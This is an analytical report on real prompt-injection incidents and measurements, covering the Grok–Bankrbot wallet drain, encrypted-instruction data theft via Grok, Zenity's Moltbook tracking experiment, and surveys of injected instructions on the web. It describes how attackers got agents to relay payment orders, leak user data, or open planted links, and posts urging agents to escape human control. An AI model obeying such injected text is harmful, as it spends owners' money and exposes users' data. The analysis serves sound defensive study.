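*Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions*, an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, describes Grok as exploiting a loophole. The Block gives a less dramatic and more convincing account, in which people asked the chatbot for names and another program acted on its answers. The OECD classed the episode as a hazard because nobody had been harmed.

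Bankr's anonymous founder, known as Deployer, made Bankrbot stop responding to Grok on X. Deployer told The Block that Grok "was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet". But the wallet still existed fourteen months later, when it held at least 3 billion DRB.

### The transfer on May 4, 2026

In the sequence of events reported in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the attacker first sent Grok's wallet a Bankr Club Membership NFT, a unique digital item that worked like a membership card. The attacker then posted an encoded message and asked Grok to translate it and pass it on to Bankrbot. The decoded text was an instruction for Bankrbot to send tokens to a particular wallet. Bankrbot sent 3 billion DRB over Base, the blockchain on which the token trades, and the recipient soon sold them.

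Bankrbot announced the transfer on X, and the blockchain has a public record of it. The evidence for the message is weaker because the attacker deleted it, so CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* had to reconstruct it from other people's posts. *Incident 1556* is based on two articles, and OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so neither database entry is an independent investigation.

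BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes the Bankr team as saying that a prompt injection "got grok to issue a transfer instruction to Bankr".

### Why Bankrbot accepted a public reply as an order

Bankr also explained in its statement why the instruction worked. It ties each wallet to an X account, "so whoever controls that account controls the wallet". This rule is reasonable for most people's accounts. Only someone who has signed in can post from them, so a post asking Bankrbot to send money is fairly good evidence that the owner wants to send it.

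Grok's account constantly posts replies to strangers, who influence what the replies say. Anyone who could get Grok to post a payment order could therefore spend from its wallet. Bankrbot correctly identified the account that posted the order but wrongly treated the post as a decision by someone entitled to spend the money.

There may have been nobody responsible for approving payments from the wallet or watching for unusual ones. The founder said that the wallet had no administrator at xAI, and Bankr said that it did not hold the wallet's keys.

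CryptoSlate argues that Grok was only doing its usual job of decoding text for users, and that the danger arose when its output reached a bot that could make payments. This seems right, because a translated payment order does nothing unless another program executes it. Training Grok to refuse encoded messages might have stopped this attack but would have left Grok connected to Bankrbot. In March 2025, users had already caused Bankrbot to issue tokens by asking Grok in plain language for names.

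A check inside Bankrbot would apply however an attacker worded the request. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) makes this point about rules that cap the amount of a transfer or restrict who can receive it. The paper also describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which sent about 52 million tokens to a stranger who had asked for roughly $320 worth of cryptocurrency. The agent's operator valued the tokens at about $450,000, more than twice the highest estimate for the Grok case. Reports called the Lobstar Wilde transfer an error, but a cap on the amount could have caught it.

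### How a stranger's gift gave the wallet more powers

Bankr gave wallets that held the membership item wider powers. AMBCrypto's *AI-linked wallet drained via prompt injection in Bankr exploit* reports that the gift unlocked transfers and swaps of one token for another. Before that, the wallet had only a limited ability to make transfers on its own.

Anyone who knows a wallet's address can send something to it, usually without the owner's consent. Bankr's rule therefore let a stranger enable payments out of someone else's wallet by sending it a membership. In this case the extra powers were useful mainly to the sender, though an ordinary customer might welcome a free membership.

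Something similar had happened in March 2025, when Bankr required an account to hold 5 million Bankr tokens before it could create a new token. Grok's wallet did not have enough. The Block reports that someone from the Bankrbot community sent the missing tokens, which allowed Bankrbot to issue DRB. Bankr later removed the requirement, but a gift could apparently still change what a wallet was able to do.

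The gift's role in 2026 is less certain than the public reply's. CryptoSlate reports that the attacker found the membership item already in the wallet, whereas the AI Incident Database, BeInCrypto and AMBCrypto say that the attacker sent it. The blockchain should show who sent the item and when. In its quoted statement, Bankr blames only the prompt injection and doesn't mention the membership. Even if CryptoSlate is right, the wallet's powers depended on what it contained, and nobody had to decide that a chatbot's account should be able to make large payments.

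### Direct injection into Grok, indirect injection into Bankrbot

The attack on Grok was direct because the attacker was Grok's user and addressed the request to it. Grok did roughly what its user asked.

The attack on Bankrbot was indirect. An order sent from the attacker's own account would have applied to the attacker's own wallet, so the order had to appear in a post from Grok's account. Bankrbot then treated text shaped by a stranger as an order from the wallet's owner. Grok was a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's example.

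This combination makes the attack hard for both Grok and Bankrbot to detect. Comet's model received the user's request and the hostile comment together, so a developer could at least try to label them differently. In the Grok case, the hostile text came from Grok's own user, and Bankrbot received an apparently normal command from the account that controlled the wallet. Grok's reply no longer showed that the order came from somebody else. Roesner and Kohlbrenner warned of a similar problem with agents that store what they read and later lose track of its source.

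Bankrbot could have avoided the problem by treating everything Grok posted as untrusted content. The block of March 2025 had the same effect.

### How the block on Grok disappeared

The founder said an earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored replies from Grok so that one language model couldn't pass an injection to another. According to BeInCrypto, Bankr's developers then rewrote the agent completely and left the block out. After the theft, Bankr restored the block in a stricter form.

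The security company Cequence says instead that the block was still in place and that the gifted membership got around it by opening another route to the wallet's tools. The founder's version is more credible because the founder is better placed to know what the code contained and was admitting Bankr's own mistake. Cequence also says that Bankr introduced the block after a "similar attack" in March 2025, but The Block's report from that month describes unwanted tokens, not theft.

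Cequence has a point about the design of the block, which covered one channel and left the payment itself unchecked. Once the block was gone, apparently nothing else prevented Grok's replies from triggering payments from the wallet. Bankr had identified the danger more than a year earlier and could have preserved the protection with a simple automated test that sent the new agent an order from Grok's account and failed if the agent obeyed.

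The restored block protects Grok's wallet, but other chatbots that post on X could have the same weakness. Bankr also lets account owners stop Bankrbot from acting on replies on X, which closes this route for any account that uses the setting. BeInCrypto presents the setting as new, while CryptoSlate says it was already available. Bankr's restrictions on IP addresses and API key permissions apply to programs that connect to it directly, so they would have done little to stop an order in a public post.

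Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* now lists a default limit of $500 per transaction, which would have blocked the payment of at least $150,000. The page does not include the date the limit took effect. Bankr also lets owners restrict payments to approved recipients, but this setting is off by default.

### How much the attacker took and returned

Reports agree that the attacker took 3 billion DRB but differ on what the tokens were worth. The AI Incident Database puts their value at about $200,000, and the OECD gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto uses $150,000 in its headline but says the tokens were worth nearly $174,000 at the time of the transfer.

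These figures correspond to prices between $50 and $67 per million tokens. This spread is unsurprising because DRB had very little trading. MEXC's *X user tricks Grok and Bankrbot into sending $200K* (2026) reports that the price crashed after the attacker sold, then recovered. The estimate therefore depends on when someone checked the price and whether they counted the quoted value or what the attacker could get, since selling so many tokens at once pushes the price down. The $174,000 figure is the most useful because BeInCrypto ties it to the time of the transfer.

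Bankr's founder said that 80 percent of the funds had come back and that the DRB community would discuss the rest. AMBCrypto gives a range of 80 to 88 percent, and MEXC says that Grok's wallet received everything back. The attacker had sold the DRB, so the money came back in two other cryptocurrencies, ether and USDC. The percentage therefore depends on the value assigned to the original tokens, which may explain part of the disagreement.

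The founder's figure of 80 percent deserves the most weight because it was the lowest given, even though Bankr had an interest in reporting a full recovery. If it is correct, between $30,000 and $40,000 was still missing when the founder spoke. CryptoSlate mentions reports that the attacker kept some of the money as an informal bug bounty, a reward for finding a flaw. A group called the DRB Task Force rejected such descriptions and called the case theft. It said the attacker offered to return the 80 percent only after community members had obtained the attacker's personal details.

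If that is true, the recovery depended on the attacker's failure to stay anonymous. A blockchain payment can't be reversed the way a bank can reverse a fraudulent transfer, so a more careful thief could probably have kept the money. Repaying the wallet also did not compensate anyone who had sold DRB while the price was down. The AI Incident Database lists holders of the token among those harmed.

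### Data theft through Grok in August 2026

A later attack targeted Grok's users and needed no second bot. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported on August 20 that researchers had made Grok leak users' chats and other personal information. The researchers had told xAI about the attack in June, but it still worked when the article appeared.

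OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026) identifies the researchers as Adversa AI and says the instructions arrived in web content that Grok processed, which makes the attack an indirect injection. Grok decrypted the hidden instructions, followed them and sent the attacker information such as the user's name, location and chat history.

The OECD entry classes the case as an incident with "actual and ongoing" harm. That seems too strong for a flaw that researchers demonstrated, since the entry names no victim. The entry also lists passwords among the stolen data, but that detail may come from a different attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Ars Technica describes in the same article.

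The entry refers to web content in general, so it does not establish that a post on X would have worked. Still, the case shows that disconnecting Grok from Bankrbot removed only one way for a stranger to exploit Grok. Bankr could protect the wallet by ignoring Grok's replies, but it could not control what Grok did with its users' conversations.

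## What did Moltbook show about posts read by thousands of agents?

The attacks on Comet and Grok did harm only after someone asked the software to do something. Agents on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened on January 28, 2026, read strangers' posts on a timer, usually with nobody watching. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht modeled the site on Reddit, with comments, votes and topic boards called "submolts". People can read it, but its rules allow only agents to post.

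Moltbook matters for prompt injection because most of its intended readers were programs that could act on what they read. It became famous because its agents appeared to be founding religions and plotting against humanity.

### Agents that check a forum on a timer

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, a free assistant that people install on their own computers. According to the broadcaster DW, OpenClaw agents connect to messaging apps such as Discord and Signal and can handle tasks without human intervention. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) reports that OpenClaw can also let an agent keep access to local files, install add-ons called skills from outside sources, and run commands on the computer. OpenClaw agents fetch Moltbook posts through an API instead of a browser. They otherwise resemble browsing agents, but their ability to act outside the browser adds danger.

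An owner connects an agent to Moltbook by installing the forum's skill, which is mostly a set of written instructions. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* explains that the skill's instructions have the agent add Moltbook to its "heartbeat", a recurring task that runs every 30 minutes by default. On each run, the agent downloads another file of instructions from Moltbook and follows it, then requests lists of posts and reads them.

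It is less clear how often a typical agent reads posts. Zenity says the agent fetches new posts at every heartbeat, but the file it quotes suggests checking the feed only every few hours. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) gives an interval of four hours or more. Moltbook may have changed its instructions, and owners could choose their own settings.

### Zenity's tracked links

A few weeks after Moltbook launched, Zenity tried to find out how many agents were actually reading it and whether posts could direct them. It published posts linking to a website it controlled. The site was harmless but recorded each visitor's IP address, which shows roughly where a computer is.

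Zenity's first post drew a few comments and some visits to the site. A modified version got no votes or comments, and Zenity was unsure whether the original had just been posted at a lucky time. To remove the effect of timing, it copied Moltbook's list of new posts to its own server, added test posts and had its own agents read the copy. These agents, which ran on models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet and Opus, ignored some posts, commented on others and sometimes opened the link. Zenity then published a larger series of posts on the real forum.

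In less than a week, the website received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 addresses in more than 70 countries. The United States accounted for 468 of the addresses, Germany for 72 and the United Kingdom for 33. Other accounts also began publishing variations of Zenity's posts without further effort from Zenity.

### What the visits prove

The visits are good evidence that agents acted on strangers' posts. Each visit required an agent to fetch a post, process its text and contact a server its owner had not chosen.

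The agents' visits to Zenity's link are weaker evidence of prompt injection, because opening a link is ordinary browsing and an owner who sends an agent to a forum probably expects it to open some. Zenity did not ask the agents to reveal a secret or run a command. It is right to argue that an attacker could have used the same method to deliver far more harmful instructions, but the experiment doesn't show how many agents would have obeyed them. In the tests by Ye and colleagues, most models rarely followed a plain command to send out a secret file.

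The thousand addresses may also represent more or fewer than a thousand agents, because several agents on one network can share an address and a laptop that moves between networks can use several. Some visits could have come from people or from search engine programs that follow links automatically. Zenity says it recorded only agents but doesn't explain how it told them apart from other visitors. Its conclusion is more cautious than its headline figure, citing "hundreds" of active agents. Zenity considers this a lower bound because many agents would never have seen the posts.

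For the same reason, the experiment gives no attack success rate. A thousand visitors would be a tiny share of the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed, but could be a large share of the agents that checked the forum while a post was visible.

Just by opening a link, an agent reveals to the attacker that it is active and loads a page that the attacker fully controls, where Moltbook's rules don't apply. The request can also carry data out, which is one of Willison's three conditions for data theft. Zenity had shown earlier that an injection against OpenClaw could give an attacker control of the user's computer. The Moltbook experiment did not repeat that attack, but it showed that an attacker could reach agents in dozens of countries within days.

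### How the feed limited a post's reach

Most posts on Moltbook had little chance of reaching many agents. Under the instructions Zenity examined, agents could fetch the 15 newest posts or the top 10 posts on a list called "Hot". The Hot list barely changed, and some posts stayed near the top for more than 17 days. Agents kept fetching and commenting on these posts, which helps explain why some had 43,000 to 113,000 comments. Zenity estimated that a new post would have needed about 1,100 upvotes in under a minute to enter the top 10.

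That left the list of new posts, where cryptocurrency spam arrived every few seconds. Zenity says in one place that an ordinary post stayed among the newest 15 for less than a minute, and in another that posts remained visible for five to ten minutes. An agent that checks the list every 30 minutes has a one in three chance of seeing a post visible for ten minutes, but only a one in thirty chance if the post lasts one minute. At Li's four-hour interval, the chances fall to one in 24 and one in 240.

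An attacker could not easily avoid the crowd of posts by using a quieter board. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) found that one board, "general", held 67.9 percent of posts from the first 12 days. Zenity reports that the default boards had more than 100,000 subscribers each, while most others had at most about 1,300. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) also found that agents concentrated their comments in fewer communities than Reddit users did. The spam therefore gave agents some accidental protection by burying hostile posts as quickly as harmless ones.

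Moltbook also limited how much each account could post. When Zenity ran its experiment, a new account could post once every two hours and, after its first day, once every 30 minutes. An account that repeated a post faced a 24-hour suspension, then a week-long one if it did so again. These rules slowed Zenity down considerably.

The forum had been much more open in its first days. 10a Labs found that one account published 4,999 posts in one minute on January 31. A related campaign that day spread injected instructions telling agents to upvote posts and follow accounts. According to Li, four accounts wrote about 32 percent of all comments before Moltbook intervened and 0.5 percent afterward.

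Later records suggest that the limits did not stop all mass posting. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) reports about 371,000 posts on February 9. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* describes an account that made 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about 425 a day. A limit of one post every half hour would have allowed 48 a day. Moltbook may have introduced that limit later, or may not have applied it to every account.

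### Why the content studies give different figures

Three analyses of Moltbook's content measured different things, so their figures are not directly comparable. 10a Labs classed 18.28 percent of posts as not benign. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) found "action-inducing" language in 18.4 percent of posts. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reported that prompt injection made up 3.7 percent of detected attacks.

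| Study | Material | Method | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts | Language model classifier, with human review of some posts | Toxic, manipulative or malicious posts | 18.28%, including 1.48% malicious |
| Manik and Wang | 39,026 posts | Word list | Posts with at least one instructing word or phrase | 18.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments | Text patterns | Types of attack, as shares of 15,915 detected attacks | 3.7% prompt injection, 31.9% social engineering |
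| Gautam and colleagues | 2,615,098 posts | 11 text patterns | Posts matching a prompt injection pattern | 0.35% |

The near match between 18.28 and 18.4 percent is a coincidence. Manik and Wang counted any post containing at least one word such as "use", "run" or "should", so a post recommending a book could qualify. Their figure shows that agents often gave each other advice or instructions, but it is of very little use for estimating how many of those instructions were hostile. They also had no information on whether any agent followed the instructions.

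10a Labs judged 18.28 percent of posts to be harmful. It labeled most of these (12.88 percent of all posts) manipulative, a hard-to-define category that includes flattery, appeals to fear and hostility toward humans. When its staff reviewed about 400 posts from across the categories, they disagreed with the classifier most often about the manipulative ones, and 10a Labs warns that it may have counted too many of them.

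The 10a Labs estimate that 1.48 percent of posts were malicious is more reliable, because a security specialist reviewed the posts the classifier flagged. Some of the malicious posts tried to steal credentials, get agents to run commands or persuade them to install untrusted skills. But the category also includes financial scams and misinformation, so the figure isn't a count of injected instructions either.

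Zhang and colleagues' 3.7 percent is a share of attacks, so it can't be compared directly with the other figures. It corresponds to about 590 prompt injections among roughly 483,000 posts and comments, or about one in 820. They put another 61.5 percent of the attacks in a separate category, API injection, where API means the interface through which agents use the site. Gautam and colleagues count instructions to make such API calls as prompt injection.

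Even this doesn't fully explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues' percentages imply about 9,800 API injections in nine days of the archive that Gautam and colleagues maintain, while Gautam and colleagues flagged 9,247 posts over 78 days. Zhang and colleagues also searched comments, which may account for part of the difference. The two teams also used different text patterns, and the choice of patterns can change the count a great deal. In a separate search of the same nine days, Zhang and colleagues found 5,105 attempts to manipulate agents, including phrases typical of prompt injection, which is more than eight times their own count of prompt injections.

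The measured rate of attacks also depends on timing, and a study of the first few days would make the forum look more hostile than it later was. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks rose to about 20 percent of content on the second day and then settled near 4 percent. Li cites an early analysis by the Simula Research Laboratory that found injected instructions in 2.6 percent of content, several times the rate in the longer archive.

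Injected instructions probably made up about 1 percent of posts or less after the first few days. Pattern matching misses unfamiliar wording, but it also flags harmless posts that quote an attack to discuss it. A low rate can still mean frequent exposure. An agent that read 15 new posts every half hour would see 720 a day, and at the archive's rate of 0.35 percent, two or three of them would match an injection pattern. If it read 15 posts every four hours instead, it would see about one match every three days.

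### Popular posts and leaked passwords

Zhang and colleagues argue that social engineering, which relies on persuasion, was the most consequential kind of attack on Moltbook. Many social engineering posts urged agents to free themselves from human control. Attack posts had an average score of 309, compared with 51 for other posts, and the four highest-scoring posts on the site were all social engineering.

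However, scores on Moltbook are poor evidence of influence. The top post had more than 730,000 points, but at most about 10,000 agents were active on any day in the study. One popular post described a flaw in the voting system and included code to exploit it, so some scores may reflect automated voting. An upvote also doesn't show that an agent followed the instructions in a post.

Replies offer slightly better evidence. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 4.9 percent of responses to attack posts were compliant and 7.5 percent were defensive, such as warnings or reports. Manik and Wang found that posts with instructing language received more warnings than other posts. Both teams sorted the replies automatically by their wording, so an agent that wrote a warning might still have followed the instruction, as might one that didn't reply.

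Brach and colleagues found that agents on Moltbook had posted passwords, API keys and recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets. Zhang and colleagues found 572 apparent API keys, posted by 101 agents. Some may have been fake or expired. Neither team shows that an injected instruction caused the leaks, and an agent that can be persuaded to post a password may also post one without any attack.

### How many of the agents were autonomous?

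Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents within days, but its unsecured database let researchers at the security firm Wiz discover that about 17,000 people owned them. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* reports that anyone could have taken an agent's API key and impersonated it. A post from a familiar account might therefore have come from an impostor until Moltbook went offline, fixed the flaw and reset the keys.

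Li tried to separate autonomous agents from accounts under human direction by looking at when they posted. An agent on a timer should post at fairly regular intervals, while an agent prompted by a person may post at any time. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between each account's posts by the average gap, so an account that posted exactly every four hours would score zero. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent scored below 0.5, which Li treats as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8 percent scored above 1.0, which Li treats as a sign of human influence.

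The method can err in both directions. Moltbook's instructions tell agents to post when they have something to share, so an autonomous agent may skip many heartbeats and look irregular. A person who schedules prewritten advertisements will look autonomous. Li also points out that irregular accounts were the first to return after the 44-hour shutdown, making up 87.7 percent of those that posted in the first six hours. But owners had to reconnect their agents after the key reset, so a quick return shows that an owner was paying attention and doesn't establish who wrote the posts.

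Other evidence suggests heavy human involvement. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, and that 13.7 percent of agents showed signs of coordination, such as shared naming patterns or identical posts. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) did not verify that the accounts it studied belonged to agents.

These doubts are serious for anyone studying machine culture but matter less for prompt injection, because, as 10a Labs notes, a hostile post is dangerous whether a person or an agent wrote it. The number of agents that read posts unattended is more important. That number is hard to estimate from posting times, since an agent may read every half hour and post only when its owner tells it to. Zenity's visitor count is more useful, and suggests that hundreds of agents, perhaps more than a thousand, were reading closely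 enough to respond during one week.

### Moltbook after Meta bought it

Meta said on March 10, 2026, that it was acquiring Moltbook, as Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026) reported. It did not disclose the price. Schlicht and co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research division. In The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent 'social network'*, a Meta spokesperson praised the founders' "always-on directory" for connecting agents and promised "secure agentic experiences", but did not announce a specific product.

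The forum stayed open. Activity had already fallen from its February peak, and Gautam and colleagues report a median of 20,421 posts a day in March and April. In June the site listed about 2.9 million registered agents, about 207,000 of them as human-verified. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, revised in October) analyzed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

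OpenClaw also continued under a new foundation after its creator, Peter Steinberger, joined OpenAI. Version 2.0, released in August, made the software easier to install but left its sandbox, which isolates untrusted code from the rest of the computer, off by default. Owners who connect a new agent to Moltbook therefore have to turn the sandbox on themselves.

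## How common are injected instructions in public posts and comments?

The share of hostile posts on Moltbook is a poor guide to sites where people talk to each other. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web pages from October 2025 and confirmed 12,075 injected instructions. Only 220 of these were in comments and other text that visitors had added. The data left out most social media, so the count mainly covers blogs, open forums and ordinary websites.

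### The search and the manual check

The pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies billions of web pages a month. Khodayari and colleagues processed about half of the October 2025 edition, covering 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Running a language model over that much text would have cost too much, so they compiled 3,963 phrases typical of injected instructions and searched for those.

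The search produced 27,860 matches. Many came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers grouped similar matches, judged whether each text was an instruction to a machine or a discussion of such instructions, and kept 43 percent. A server sends HTTP headers along with a page, but a browser doesn't display them. The reviewers accepted matches in these headers without further checks because such phrases have no ordinary use there.

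The confirmed injections were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. On Moltbook, roughly one post in 290 matched an injection pattern. The units differ, since a page can hold many posts, but the gap is large enough to show that the rate depends heavily on which sites are searched.

### Who wrote the instructions

| Who placed them | Injections | Share | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
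| The site's operator | 9,731 | 80.6% | 7,491 | 179 |
| Outsiders whose listings the site carries, such as job ads | 2,124 | 17.6% | 2,058 | 25 |
| Visitors, in comments and similar text | 220 | 1.8% | 127 | 81 |

The figure of 1.8 percent understates how common commenters were, because an operator can add an instruction to every page of a site with one setting. Of the operators' injections, 5,408 were in HTTP headers, which a commenter cannot write. Counted by host, comments account for 81 of the 285 affected sites, or 28 percent, with an average of fewer than three such injections per site.

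Outsiders also write job ads and marketplace listings. When these are counted with comments, people other than the site's operator wrote 19.4 percent of the injections, though nearly all of those were on 25 hosts.

The 127 pages are about one in 9.4 million of those searched, but this is not the chance that a particular comment contains an injection, because many of the other pages probably had no comments. Calculating that chance would require the number of comments in the archive, which the researchers did not count.

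### What the instructions were for

To study the purposes of the injected instructions, Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 injections found through Censys and Shodan, search engines that index internet-connected servers, including some that no other website links to. This brought the collection to 15,387 injections. The shares below add up to more than 100 percent because one instruction can have several purposes.

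| Purpose | Injections | Share | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | 57.8% | Return nonsense or endless text |
| Protecting content or personal data | 4,093 | 26.6% | Don't copy this page or train on it |
| Exposing AI bots | 3,096 | 20.1% | Give a telltale response on a form |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17.1% | Drop the current task for another |
| Promoting something | 1,521 | 9.9% | Praise a product or favor an applicant |
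| Stealing data | 13 | 0.1% | Reveal hidden instructions or secrets |

Much of this is website owners defending themselves against companies that collect their pages to train AI. Even the largest category, which Khodayari and colleagues class as offensive, includes some of it. For example, one instruction to return random numbers comes with a notice about using the site's content for training. A browsing agent that reads such a page for an ordinary user may still follow the instruction and return a useless summary, even though the instruction was aimed at crawlers collecting training data.

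Thirteen injections tried to steal data. Nine asked for the system's hidden instructions and four for secrets such as passwords or keys. Some of these were probably jokes, including one that also requested a limerick about cheese. Attacks like the one Brave staged against Comet were very rare in this collection. But comments make up only 1.4 percent of the collection, so the purposes of its injections mostly reflect what site operators want. People who plant instructions in comments may want something else.

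### What the count leaves out

Google scanned the Common Crawl web archive and published its results in April 2026. The archive skips websites that require a login or disallow crawlers, which Google says excludes most content from LinkedIn, Facebook and X. Brand-monitoring and recruiting agents do much of their reading on those sites. Google says people have observed prompt injections on social media, but it is leaving them for a separate study.

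The phrase search also misses injections that avoid the usual phrases, such as Hossen's, which read like a normal work note. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99 percent of the injections told the model to abandon its current task, and they suggest that defenders look for this pattern first. The figure is that high partly because many of the phrases they searched for were orders to ignore earlier instructions. Subtler injections may be common, but the search would find few of them.

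The search can also miss instructions that are in other languages, in images, or shown only to AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound.

A monthly snapshot would also usually miss a comment that a moderator deletes within hours, though an agent could have read it before then. Many injected instructions last much longer. Among the affected pages for which the team found an older copy, 65.8 percent already contained an injection a year earlier. But when the team reloaded pages in January 2026, about a third of the 4,608 instructions that had been in ordinary page elements were gone. Some had been in expired listings or in content that somebody had since removed.

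### Evidence that attacks are increasing

Google repeated its scan on several editions of Common Crawl and found 32 percent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It searched for known phrases, had its Gemini model judge the purpose of each match, and then had people review the results. Google does not say how many malicious injections it found. If the count rose only from 50 to 66, the increase could easily be due to chance or to a single website.

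Most of the injected instructions Google found were simple. It saw pranks and attempts to promote a business in AI answers or drive AI crawlers away. A small number were attempts to steal data or delete files. Many appeared to come from individual website owners running experiments. Google concluded that attackers had not yet adopted the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025, and it expects attacks to increase in number and quality.

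Security companies have found more serious cases. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, described a scam page selling "military glasses" that contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve it as an advertisement. Unit 42 called this the first such attack it had seen in real use, but knew of no confirmed case of one fooling a working ad checker. It also listed twelve other cases, including attempts to make agents send money or delete a database.

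Of the injections Unit 42 detected, 14.2 percent tried to destroy data. Khodayari and colleagues put only about 1 percent of theirs in the closest category, destructive commands. The difference is probably mainly because Unit 42 drew on detections from its own company's security systems, while Khodayari and colleagues searched a general archive. Unit 42 reports only shares of injections, so its figures don't measure how common the attacks are.

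Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) describes two live campaigns. In the first, attackers used a fake documentation page to tell AI agents that they needed a $3 license to fix a programming error, and gave them ways to pay. Zscaler tested the page on an agent that had a payment tool with no spending limit, using 26 models and no real money. Four models completed the payment: two Meta Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

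The second campaign used a fake version of DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Two of the 26 models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the fake site as legitimate, each in a different test. When Zscaler also gave the models the real DeBank site for comparison, none classified the fake one as legitimate.

These tests show that a live scam can work on some models, but not that it had worked on anyone's agent. The cryptocurrency wallet in the first campaign had received payments, but they were larger than the page requested, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier scams.

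The reports also overlap. Unit 42 listed a site that tries to make agents buy running shoes, and Zscaler connects the same site to the payment scam it reported. Two companies reporting similar attacks a few months apart may therefore have found the same attacker. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (April 2026) adds ten cases, including financial fraud and the theft of access keys, but a list of cases cannot establish a trend either.

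By the summer, criminals were advertising tools for these attacks. Proofpoint, another security company, found subscriptions from about $150 a month that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing injected instructions. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the discussions took place on closed criminal forums. The advertisements don't prove that the tools work, and Proofpoint described the methods as still experimental. According to *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026), the company had not established that criminals were using them widely.

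These security companies all sell protection against such attacks, so they have a reason to emphasize the growth. Their evidence is also mostly about websites and files that attackers control. None of the four generators that Proofpoint lists is for social media posts. A criminal could copy the text into a comment, but the reports do not show how often this happens.

### How often models obeyed the instructions

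Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections they had collected worked. They picked 100 distinct ones at random, each with the page it came from, and had 13 models summarize every page in four formats. They read all 5,200 results and counted an attack as successful if the model did what the injected instruction asked instead of summarizing the page. The models had no tools, so the test measured only whether injections changed the text they wrote, not whether injections could make them take actions.

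The models obeyed the injected instructions in 81 runs, or 1.6 percent. The rate varied widely with the format in which they received the page. It was 3.9 percent for plain text, 1.1 percent for HTML (the code that describes a page's structure and appearance), 1.1 percent for a structured snapshot of the displayed page, and 0.2 percent for the server's complete raw response.

The rates for HTML and raw responses are lower partly because some runs failed. These inputs were too long for some models' context, and a fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of the raw runs ended in errors. Leaving those runs out raises the rates to about 1.4 percent for HTML and 0.3 percent for raw responses, still well below the rate for plain text. Khodayari and colleagues think HTML helps because the model can see that an instruction was in a hidden part of the page, whereas in plain text it looks like any other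 sentence.

That explanation is worrying for social media, because a comment that everyone can see has no hidden placement for the HTML to reveal. The plain-text rate may therefore be the better guide to how models treat comments, whatever format the models receive.

Small models obeyed injected instructions most often, in 4.2 percent of runs. The rate was 1.2 percent for large models with downloadable weights and 0.6 percent for medium-sized ones. It was also 0.6 percent for closed models, which are available only through their makers' services. The closed-model figure is based on 5 successful injections in 800 runs with only two models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini.

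The closed models also flagged the injection in about a quarter of their runs, compared with 4.8 percent for small models. In six runs, a model flagged the instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

The sample came from a collection full of pranks and anti-crawler notices, so these rates are mostly for crude instructions. They could be too low for a carefully written attack, or too high for one that asks for something obviously harmful. Results from tests of complete agents, which can click and send messages, vary widely by attack.

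### How small risks add up

A low rate can still produce a high risk for an agent that meets many injections. Let *p* be the chance that the agent obeys any one of them, and *k* the number it meets. The chance that it ignores one is 1 − *p*. If the encounters are independent, the chance that it ignores all of them is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that it obeys at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At the closed models' rate of 0.6 percent, the chance that at least one injection succeeds is about 45 percent for 100 injections and about 6 percent for 10, assuming each succeeds or fails independently.

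The result is sensitive to *p*, and five successes are too few to estimate *p* precisely. If the 800 runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2 and 1.5 percent, so the chance of at least one success in 100 injections could be between just under 20 and nearly 80 percent. The 0.6 percent is also an average over four formats, while a real agent may always use the same one. On plain text, every group of models had a rate of at least 2.4 percent. At 2.4 percent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is 91 percent.

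The independence assumption probably makes these figures too high. In the collection, 54 templates account for 95 percent of the injections, so an agent that encounters 100 will see many near-copies. A model that ignored a text once will probably ignore it again. If all 100 were identical and the model always responded the same way, the chance of at least one success would be 0.6 percent, the same as for a single injection.

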